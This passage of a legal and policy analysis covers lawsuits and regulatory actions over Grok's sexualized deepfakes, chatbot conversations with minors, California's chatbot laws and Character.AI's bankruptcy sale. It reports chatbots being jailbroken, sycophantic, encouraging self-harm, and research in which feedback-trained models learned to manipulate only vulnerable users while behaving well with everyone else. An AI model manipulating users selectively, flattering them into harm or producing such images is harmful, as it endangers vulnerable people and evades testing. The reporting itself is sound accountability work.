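Oregon's claims fall under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Rayfield alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and did not disclose risks they knew about. He also calls some of their practices "unconscionable", a legal term for conduct so unfair that a court should not tolerate it. Jones argues under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act that the companies falsely claimed to have put safeguards in place and enforced them.

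Both states attack the companies' claim of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and X's 14 January announcement about edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Jones calls the January statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make such images through the standalone app and website, Rankin reported.

These statements may be harder to prove false than they look. X's announcement was about the @Grok account, and Reuters found afterwards that the account no longer produced as many of the pictures, although the chatbot still made them. X can argue that the announcement was true of the one product it mentioned. The states would have to show that ordinary readers took it to mean that Grok as a whole had stopped. That seems a fair reading, since few people distinguish between an account, a chatbot and an app with the same name. "Zero tolerance" is vaguer,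 because it could be a promise that the images will not appear or only that X will suspend people who post them.

The largest surge came between 31 December and 8 January, so nobody whose photo a user altered in those days could have relied on X's 14 January announcement. For that period, the states must base their claims on the older policies or on Oregon's claim that the companies hid known risks.

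### Evidence that the design was deliberate

Rayfield says Grok lacked protections that he considers standard in the industry. These include adequate red-teaming before release (testers trying to make a product generate output it shouldn't), filters on requests and results, outside evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks people used to get around the rules. xAI says it filters both requests and results, so the dispute will be over whether those filters were adequate. The states may have a stronger case on outside evaluations, because xAI should be able to produce a report if it commissioned one.

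Jones relies partly on xAI's own words. Grok's published system prompt, its standing instructions, told it to "assume good intent" and imposed few limits on sexual content. xAI also advertised Grok as having a "rebellious streak" and being willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject. Jones treats this advertising as a sign that executives knew what Grok could produce, The Record reported. The advertising is weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot can be rude about politics without generating images that undress people. The system prompt is better evidence because it governed what Grok did. Jones also alleges that users openly traded "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's limits, and that the companies were slow to respond.

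Both states say Musk's companies used sexual content to win users for a product that was behind its competitors. French prosecutors similarly think Musk may have encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde story cited by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If the states can confirm that figure, it would probably hurt the companies more than any slogan, because it would show how little they spent on the protection they advertised.

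Rankin notes that both complaints draw heavily on news investigations and use the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualized images. They also state that nearly 30 percent of the images of apparent children that the center had identified were still on X a week or more later. The center found 101 such images in its sample, so about 30 remained. That is a small number for measuring how well X removes material, though each image left up is a serious failure.

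Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X Corp. sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Those reports rose 88 percent, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The figures are consistent with Oregon's case but don't prove it, because they cover everything on X, not just what Grok made, and a company that starts looking harder will file more reports.

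Rayfield and Jones haven't published any internal emails showing that executives knew the assurances were false. They may get such evidence now that they have sued. California had most of the same public material by February, so a lack of published evidence doesn't fully explain why Bonta had not sued by December. He may want the internal records first, or he may want to see how judges treat the other states' claims.

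### What the states want

Both states want injunctions against the alleged practices, civil penalties, their legal costs and the return of profits from the violations. Jones is asking for $2,500 for each "willful violation", the same as the maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law, and will have to prove the number of violations at trial.

As in California, the total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Virginia has millions of X accounts, according to a statement in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026). The penalty would be $2.5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of one million account holders, but $12,500 if it counted only five false statements.

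Jones also has to show that an inaccurate statement was "willful," and X will probably say that it believed its new filters worked. The tests that journalists published within days of the January announcement could help him, especially if X learned of the results and left the statement unchanged.

An injunction may matter more than money to the people in the pictures. But if a court only ordered the companies to stop making false claims, they could comply by promising less, without fixing Grok. The states therefore need an order that covers Grok itself, and Oregon's claim of unconscionable practices is probably a better basis for one than the false advertising claim.

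### Deception or the images themselves

To use California's deepfake law against xAI, Bonta would have to prove nudity or sexual conduct, lack of consent, disclosure and xAI's responsibility for each image. Most bikini edits would not meet the nudity or sexual conduct requirement.

A deception claim avoids nearly all of that. Rayfield and Jones must show that a statement to consumers was false or misleading, and Jones must also show willfulness to get penalties. They don't have to settle who "created" a picture or show that it contains nudity. X promised in January to stop edits that put people in "revealing clothing", which covers more than California's definition of a nude image, and a state can hold a company to a promise that is broader than the law.

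The approach also weakens xAI's likely defense under Section 230, because X wrote its own safety announcements. In October 2025 a Richmond judge refused to dismiss a case against TikTok under the same Virginia statute and held that Section 230 did not bar it, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*. TikTok is free to use, so the ruling also makes it harder for X to argue that people with free accounts are not consumers. But it was an early trial court ruling and doesn't bind Oregon's judges.

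The main weakness of using consumer law is that it protects people who used or bought something. If a colleague uses the Grok app to make a nude picture of a woman who has never opened X, her injury comes from the picture rather than from any advertisement. California's law gives her a claim of her own if someone disclosed the picture, while Virginia's case treats her injury mainly as evidence that the company misled its users.

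The states say the companies hid how unsafe Grok was, yet they also say the companies advertised spicy mode as a selling point. X could reply that nobody who read the marketing expected Grok to avoid sexual content. The states' best response is that adults who want sexual pictures of imaginary people have not agreed to sexual pictures of themselves. xAI advertised sexual pictures of imaginary people, but its policies appeared to rule out such pictures of real people.

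xAI blames users, and this defense works differently in the two kinds of case. If a state sues over the images, xAI can point to the user who asked for them. In July it took that argument to court by suing a user, while other plaintiffs were arguing that xAI was responsible, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, observed.

In a deception case, users' bad behavior is a much weaker defense, because X and xAI had told people they were protected from exactly that behavior. A company can still argue that it never promised complete protection, and xAI now words its statements more carefully. In November it said its protections were "designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of minors or real people. A court would have trouble calling that false just because some requests got through.

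On the evidence so far, the deception claims look easier to win than a case under California's deepfake law, at least for the bikini pictures, but they match the wrong done less closely. The Unfair Competition Law lets Bonta bring claims over the images and over misleading statements in the same suit.

### Baltimore and the private lawsuits

Baltimore tried the consumer protection approach eight months before the two states. It sued X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX on 24 March 2026 under a city ordinance, seeking civil penalties and an injunction, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026). The city argues that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. This claim is broader than the one about X's January announcement, and it covers the weeks when most of the pictures appeared. But "safe" is a vague word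 to base a case on. No ruling on the city's claims had become public by early December.

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in federal court in California in March. They say someone used the company's AI models to make nude images of them, according to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). They filed the suit as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many with similar complaints.

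The teenagers' case differs from most complaints about Grok because they allege that the images were made with other companies' apps that ran on xAI's technology. xAI can therefore blame both the person who made the images and the company that ran the app. The teenagers have to connect xAI to what its customer did, probably by showing that it supplied the model without adequate limits or ignored signs of abuse. If they win, AI developers in general could no longer assume that customers who buy access to a model take on all the risk.

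By July their lawyers had added plaintiffs, including the Wyoming woman who says her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of images of her. One of her lawyers told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that police had told the woman he chose Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other AI models. This account is secondhand, but if he or the police confirm it in court, it would undercut the claim that a determined abuser would have made the images with any product.

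No judge had publicly decided by early December whether the teenagers' claims can succeed, or whether Section 230 blocks them.

A separate class action by women whose photos Grok altered has moved further. One woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed the original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in San José on 23 January, a week after Bonta's letter. xAI later asked the court to make the women reveal their names. The judge refused, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. That ruling matters to other victims, who might not sue over a humiliating picture if they had to give their names. The court also refused to pause or move the case, but these rulings don't decide whether xAI broke the law.

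Another proposed class action concerns Grok's training. The plaintiff alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive pictures back into the model to train it to make more, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If this is true, xAI could hardly defend itself by blaming users, because it alone decides what goes into its training data. Outsiders can't check the allegation without the company's records.

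### Britain's investigation of X

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Its power comes from the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering NCII and CSAM, and remove such material swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom can examine whether X prepared properly for what its users might do, without having to prove that X created a picture or lied about one, so blaming the users is only a partial defence.

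Ofcom can impose far larger penalties than California can. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

But Ofcom decided on 3 February that the act gave it no jurisdiction over xAI, Grok's maker, in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom can therefore pursue X for pictures that @Grok posted, but the case does not cover the standalone Grok app, one of the main sources of fully nude images.

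On 17 February, the day of Bonta's Reuters interview, Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X. In February and March, its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Bonta would need this sort of testing to check xAI's assurances, and Ofcom had a formal program for it within five weeks of opening its case.

Ofcom also used its legal powers to demand information from X. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports one problem that X had fixed. Under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could open pornography that was meant to be behind an age check. This had little to do with the Grok images that prompted the investigation. Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children, without reaching a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

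Ofcom's narrower investigation of X may move faster. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It had not announced one by early December, 11 months into the investigation, but it had promised another update before the end of the year.

### The European Union

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle. She argues that Grok was either part of X or a system closely related to it, so X was required to assess it.

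That looks like the simplest accusation anyone has made about these images. The Commission could compare X's reports with the product X was running, without examining any pictures or guessing what users intended. X could say that xAI offered Grok as a separate service, but that is hard to accept for @Grok, which posted its pictures in conversations on X. X also rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item", although it called the problem "highly adversarial" in the same set of reports.

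The case may be a harder test of the law than Vergnolle suggests. She considers it easy because nobody doubts that CSAM is illegal, but she counts all of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated 23,000 pictures of apparent children as CSAM, and some may not meet the legal definition. Her worry about political pressure is more convincing, since the US administration wants Europe to enforce the act less strictly. As of 3 December, the Commission had reached no outcome.

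The EU added a rule to its AI Act that has banned AI systems for making nonconsensual sexual images or CSAM since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the political agreement in May covered both systems built for that purpose and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use.

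The part about safety measures is the relevant one for Grok because, unlike California's "primary purpose" test, it can cover a general chatbot whose safeguards are too weak, whatever the company says the product is for. The ban applies to users only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

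A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But one national regulator said before the final vote that the EU had not fully settled how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the European AI Office, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The ban came too late to cover last winter's pictures, so it can apply to xAI only for what Grok does from now on, and the dispute would then be over what counts as "reasonable".

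### Court orders and national blocks

A binding order came sooner in the Netherlands, where the foundation Offlimits took xAI to court itself rather than wait for a regulator. In the spring, the Amsterdam District Court issued an interim ban on Grok making nonconsensual nudes. Bonta could ask a California judge for a similar interim order, but only after filing a lawsuit.

Canada's privacy commissioner investigated under the federal privacy law, PIPEDA, on the theory that editing someone's photograph is a use of their personal information. That theory covers images of people in bikinis as well as nudes, whether private or published, so it applies to more of the images than California's deepfake law does. Enforcement is the weakness, because the commissioner can recommend changes but has to go to the Federal Court for an order.

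Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January while most governments were still asking questions. A government can impose a ban without proving anything about a particular picture, but the ban stops harmless uses along with abusive ones. Both countries restored access within about a month, after X told them it had added safeguards. The bans got Musk's attention quickly, but the two governments ended up relying on the same kind of assurance that Oregon and Virginia now call false.

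| Authority | Legal basis | Action | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Sued 23 November | Pending |
| Virginia | Consumer Protection Act | Sued 23 November | Pending |
| New Mexico | State law | Sued 1 December | Pending |
| Baltimore | City consumer protection ordinance | Sued 24 March | No public ruling on the claims |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Opened investigation of X on 12 January; narrowed it on 14 October | Open, no findings |
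| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened investigation of X in January | Open, no outcome |
| European Union | AI Act | Banned nudification systems | Ban applies from 2 December |
| Amsterdam District Court | Civil suit by Offlimits | Ordered an interim ban in spring | Interim order issued |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | PIPEDA | Investigated X and xAI | Findings published |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Government powers to block online services | Temporary bans in January | Lifted |

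## Chatbots that sexualize minors or give suicide instructions

In his Reuters interview, Bonta called it unacceptable for chatbots to have sexual conversations with minors or give suicide instructions. These conversations happen in private, so nobody can count them the way researchers counted @Grok's public posts. Much of what is known about them comes from lawsuits by families who found the chat logs afterwards.

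Bonta had been raising the subject with AI companies since August 2025, when he and 43 other attorneys general wrote to them about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," wrote Raoul, Jackson and colleagues (2025). Internal Meta documents had prompted the letter by showing that the company had approved sexualized role-play with children as young as eight, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). Tennessee lists 13 recipients, while the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* counts 12, probably because Tennessee lists both Luka and its product, Replika. The recipients included OpenAI and xAI. Bonta sent xAI his letter about Grok five months later.

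That same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his death, Fortune (2025) reported. Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, then met with OpenAI and wrote to its board. In the letter, they cited news reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides and reminded the board that their two states could review its plan to restructure the company, according to *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025). Bonta told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effect on children and teenagers, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

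Bonta softened his tone on 23 September, when he said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Altman and by what OpenAI had done since the suit, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in distress, and controls that let parents link their accounts to a child's. His praise was for the company's cooperation and new features, and he did not cite any test showing that ChatGPT had become safer.

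In December 2025 another group of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies and products about flattering and delusional answers. They asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office. Bonta apparently did not sign, since the Hartford Business Journal's list of signers does not include California.

### How these conversations develop

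Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this training can make a chatbot too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people's answers did. If people's answers endorsed such behavior 20 times in 100, AI answers would do so about 30 times.

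In that study, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models and then tested the effects of sycophancy on more than 2,400 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted such models more and wanted to use them again, so a company that fixes the problem may lose customers. The same tendency would be dangerous in a chatbot talking to a suicidal teenager, though the study did not test that situation.

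Williams and colleagues found a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), when they trained models to win approval from simulated users. One model urged a man who was trying to quit methamphetamine to take some to get through the week. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Governor's Veto* (2025), quotes that answer as an example of what chatbots can do. But the researchers produced this behavior in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often a commercial chatbot would give such advice. Their more useful finding is that even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so a tester who doesn't pose as a vulnerable person could miss the problem.

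Role-play creates a different risk because the model is supposed to stay in character. On Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot he had named after a television character. When he wrote about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot told him not to hurt himself, but it answered as a distraught lover and continued the romance. A filter that looks only for suicide instructions would not have blocked that exchange. The software needed to stop the role-play and direct him to help.

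Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, and after hundreds of messages that text may influence the reply more than the model's safety training does. ChatGPT has also had a memory feature since 2024 that carries personal details from one conversation to the next, according to Florida's complaint against OpenAI. The Raine family's suit describes months of conversations, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Investigators who test a chatbot with single questions would miss this kind of failure.

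Companies also often don't know how old a user is, because many rely on the birth date the user types in. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which produced the estimate of three million Grok images, set up ChatGPT accounts as fictional 13-year-olds for its report *Fake Friend*. Its researchers used 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then repeated the prompts on a larger scale and judged more than half of the 1,200 answers harmful. They had chosen the prompts to draw out dangerous answers, so this is not the rate an ordinary teenager would encounter. The test also predates OpenAI's parental controls.

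Age matters more for sexual conversations than for suicide instructions. A company that offers sexual role-play to adults has to work out which users are children. Suicide instructions are dangerous to adults too, so a company can block them for everyone without knowing anyone's age.

### What SB 243 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, on 13 October 2025 as part of a package on children's online safety (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of a companion chatbot covers an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. This is wider than the usual meaning, which is a chatbot designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship.

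Because of the word "capable", the law probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use as friends whether or not the developer intended it. The law exempts customer service bots, tools for a company's internal work, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, wherever the company is based.

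The rules on suicide protect users of any age. Operators may let a chatbot talk to users only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. (In the United States, anyone can call or text 988.) Operators must also publish the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

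If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI. By default, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. These reminders may help, but they don't control what the chatbot writes.

SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit pictures for minors or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A chatbot could describe a sexual scene to a 14-year-old in words alone without clearly doing either, so the law covers only part of one of the two kinds of conversation that Bonta called unacceptable. The rule is narrower than many summaries suggest. Newsom, for example, wrote that the law requires operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for minors.

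The duties to minors also depend on whether the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. A company that never asks a user's age may be able to say it didn't know, so the law gives companies some reason not to find out.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't give the attorney general a separate right to sue, but he could still sue over violations under the Unfair Competition Law. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry pressure had watered it down. His criticism is fair for the sexual content rule but too harsh for the suicide rules, which apply whether or not the company knows the user's age.

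### The vetoed bill and its replacement

Steyer's group had sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of behaviors including encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; engaging in sexually explicit interactions; providing therapy without a professional's supervision; and putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, Newsday reported.

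Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. He called the conversations the vetoed bill targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. He argued that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely. A coalition of technology companies had made a similar case, saying that an operator could be liable if its chatbot gave ordinary advice on healthy eating to a child with an undisclosed eating disorder.

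Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with "Big Tech", according to Tech Policy Press. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that she maintained the bill would still have allowed educational tools. But the companies had a point about the wording. Almost any chatbot will occasionally produce something it shouldn't, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that every chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of the listed behaviors. A rule requiring companies to prove a low failure rate through testing would have been easier to meet than one about what a chatbot is capable of.

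Newsom promised to work on a new bill in 2026. Common Sense Media first joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, so that voters could enact the rules directly. Other child safety groups objected to both the measure and the process, and the two sponsors dropped it. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* calls the bill Adam's Law, evidently after Adam Raine.

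The Assembly passed SB 1119 on 31 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September, as one of 13 bills on children's online safety that MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) described. It amends part of the earlier law, SB 243, and adds a new chapter of rules.

The version that legislators considered in late June, before the final amendments, required operators to assess the risks to children, reduce them, and have outside auditors check the results every year. It did not repeat AB 1064's ban on access, but by default it limited a child to an hour per conversation and two hours a day in total. If a child's account was linked to a parent's and showed a substantial risk of harm, the company would have to notify the parent within 12 hours.

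The June version also dealt with two weaknesses in SB 243. Its limits on sexual content covered obscene conversations as well as pictures, and it required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" answers to children. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, counted per child. Children who suffered actual harm, or parents acting for them, could also sue.

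It would also have given the attorney general regulatory duties. He would have had to write rules for the audits and set up a public system for reporting incidents by January 2028, and the companies would have sent him their audit reports in confidence. If the signed law kept those provisions, Bonta now has a legal basis for the word "regulation" in his program's name, which he lacked when he announced the program.

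### The state lawsuits over chatbot conversations

Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from chatbot conversations, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to harm themselves.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also named Altman personally and accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). He sued under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and also claimed public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety.

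Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters, and addicted minors to a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect their data. The state says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. Uthmeier also accuses OpenAI of assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Oregon and Virginia later took a similar approach to Grok.

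The claim about promises to parents looks easier to prove than the public nuisance claim, since OpenAI published its advertisements and Florida can compare them with the chat logs. To win on public nuisance, the state probably has to show that the conversations contributed to the deaths and shootings, and OpenAI can point to other causes in each person's life. The complaint also covers much more than harm to children. Florida objects that advertisements about farming and a family tamale business don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and these objections could distract from the more serious ones.

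Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they also allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say in their complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Its protections may well be better than its competitors', but that doesn't establish that they work.

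California does not appear to have joined these suits. Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI at the time, and the case it filed in November concerns out-of-control AI agents rather than conversations with users.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Earlier that year, it had settled several suits over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. The company planned to auction its app and its users' accounts and conversations on 1 December.

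On 24 November Bonta and 41 other attorneys general announced that they opposed the planned sale. It covered more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the second figure counts users who had declared that they were under 18. It therefore excludes children who lied about their age. The coalition represented 41 states and the District of Columbia, and Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names states led by both parties.

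Some of the conversations were sexual exchanges between characters and children. In others, users had told "therapist" or "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The buyer would also get users' profiles, their IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to people it flagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

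Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid. It offered $10 million in cash, and its contract did not limit how it could use the data or pass it on, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The buyer also would not have to honor users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

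The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of this information, especially chats that users wrote as minors or that contained sensitive data. They also argued that anyone who took over the platform would have to provide the safeguards required by companion chatbot laws, such as California's SB 243. They asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from any sale. Bonta called the plan "appalling" and said bankruptcy should not be a way around consumer protection.

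The states also asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, but he approved it on the day Bonta announced the objection. However, the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that about $24.7 million of the bid was cash. Disney won a separate license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Neither deal was final by early December. The court had scheduled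 a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the states were still objecting.

Character.AI said the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. It also denied that this was a sale to a data broker, saying that Smirks and Pangs would keep running the app and that users needed their chat histories. Excluding minors' accounts meets much of the states' minimum demand on children, but the sale could still include the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult, or chats that someone who is now 19 wrote at 15. The states had specifically objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors. About 19 million other accounts remain in the sale, many with conversations that adults would not want a stranger to own. The company said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards but announced no limit on how the buyer could use those chats.

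### Objections to stricter rules

A rule against sexual conversations with children has a good chance of surviving if companies challenge it under the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling. Even if the output is speech, states have long been able to keep minors from some sexual material that adults may see, and in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

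Rules on suicide are harder to write. Novels, news reports and prevention websites discuss suicide, and a vague rule could push companies into blocking them. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. By that reasoning, a state has a better chance of defending a rule against suicide instructions, which Bonta singled out, than a rule against any answer that might encourage a suicidal thought.

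Age checks reduce users' privacy. Asking for a birth date reveals little but stops hardly anyone. An identity document or a face scan works better, but it requires adults as well as minors to hand over sensitive information. A company could lose or misuse that information, or go bankrupt while holding it. Character.AI's sale makes the last risk easy to imagine. Legislators could reduce these risks by requiring companies to delete the information after checking it. They could also apply some rules regardless of age, as SB 243 does with its suicide rules.

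Parental alerts could save the life of a child whose parents didn't know anything was wrong. But they could also lead a teenager who is afraid of a parent to stop confiding in the chatbot, or to switch to one that doesn't send alerts.

Some teenagers also value these conversations, and a lonely teenager may have nobody else to talk to late at night. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary accepts in *Companion Chatbots* (2026) that companion chatbots can offer "support and comfort". Arguing for AB 1064, Common Sense Media reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025. About a third used them for social purposes, and often found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. About a third of users also reported bad experiences, such as discomfort with what the chatbot did. Satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit, because the Stanford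 study found that people also prefer models that flatter them.

This objection is strong against a ban on access, whether imposed by a state or chosen by a company. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in 2025, which ended both the danger and any comfort those users got from the conversations. The objection is much weaker against SB 243, which requires a referral to a crisis service and lets the conversation continue. The one-hour limit in the June version of SB 1119 falls between the two. It would interrupt the long exchanges in which safeguards can fail, but it could also cut a teenager off in the middle of a crisis unless the company made an exception.

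## Connecticut's comparison of AI harm with the opioid crisis

William Tong called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time" in the same interview in which Bonta described his AI program. Tong said it was shaping up to be a bigger battle than the one over opioids and that it "affects all of our children," Reuters reported.

Two months earlier, in December 2025, Tong had made a similar argument about social media alone as he began a one-year term as president of the National Association of Attorneys General. *As Tong takes leadership of attorneys general, states confront tech on AI* (Swift, 2025) reports that he saw the coming trials of Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube as the successor to the states' fights over tobacco and opioids, because all three involved addiction. By February he had added AI to the comparison, although the states had spent years investigating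 social media companies and had only begun to investigate AI companies.

Other Connecticut officials shared Tong's worry. In late January, Tong and Governor Ned Lamont proposed mental health warnings on social media (Keller, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Laws Eyed By Conn. Governor, AG*). On 5 February, Tong and state senator James Maroney announced plans to regulate minors' online activity and protect residents' data (CT Mirror, 2026). Lamont has often talked about children becoming addicted to apps, but neither he nor Maroney appears to have compared AI with opioids that month.

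### Connecticut's AI laws and enforcement

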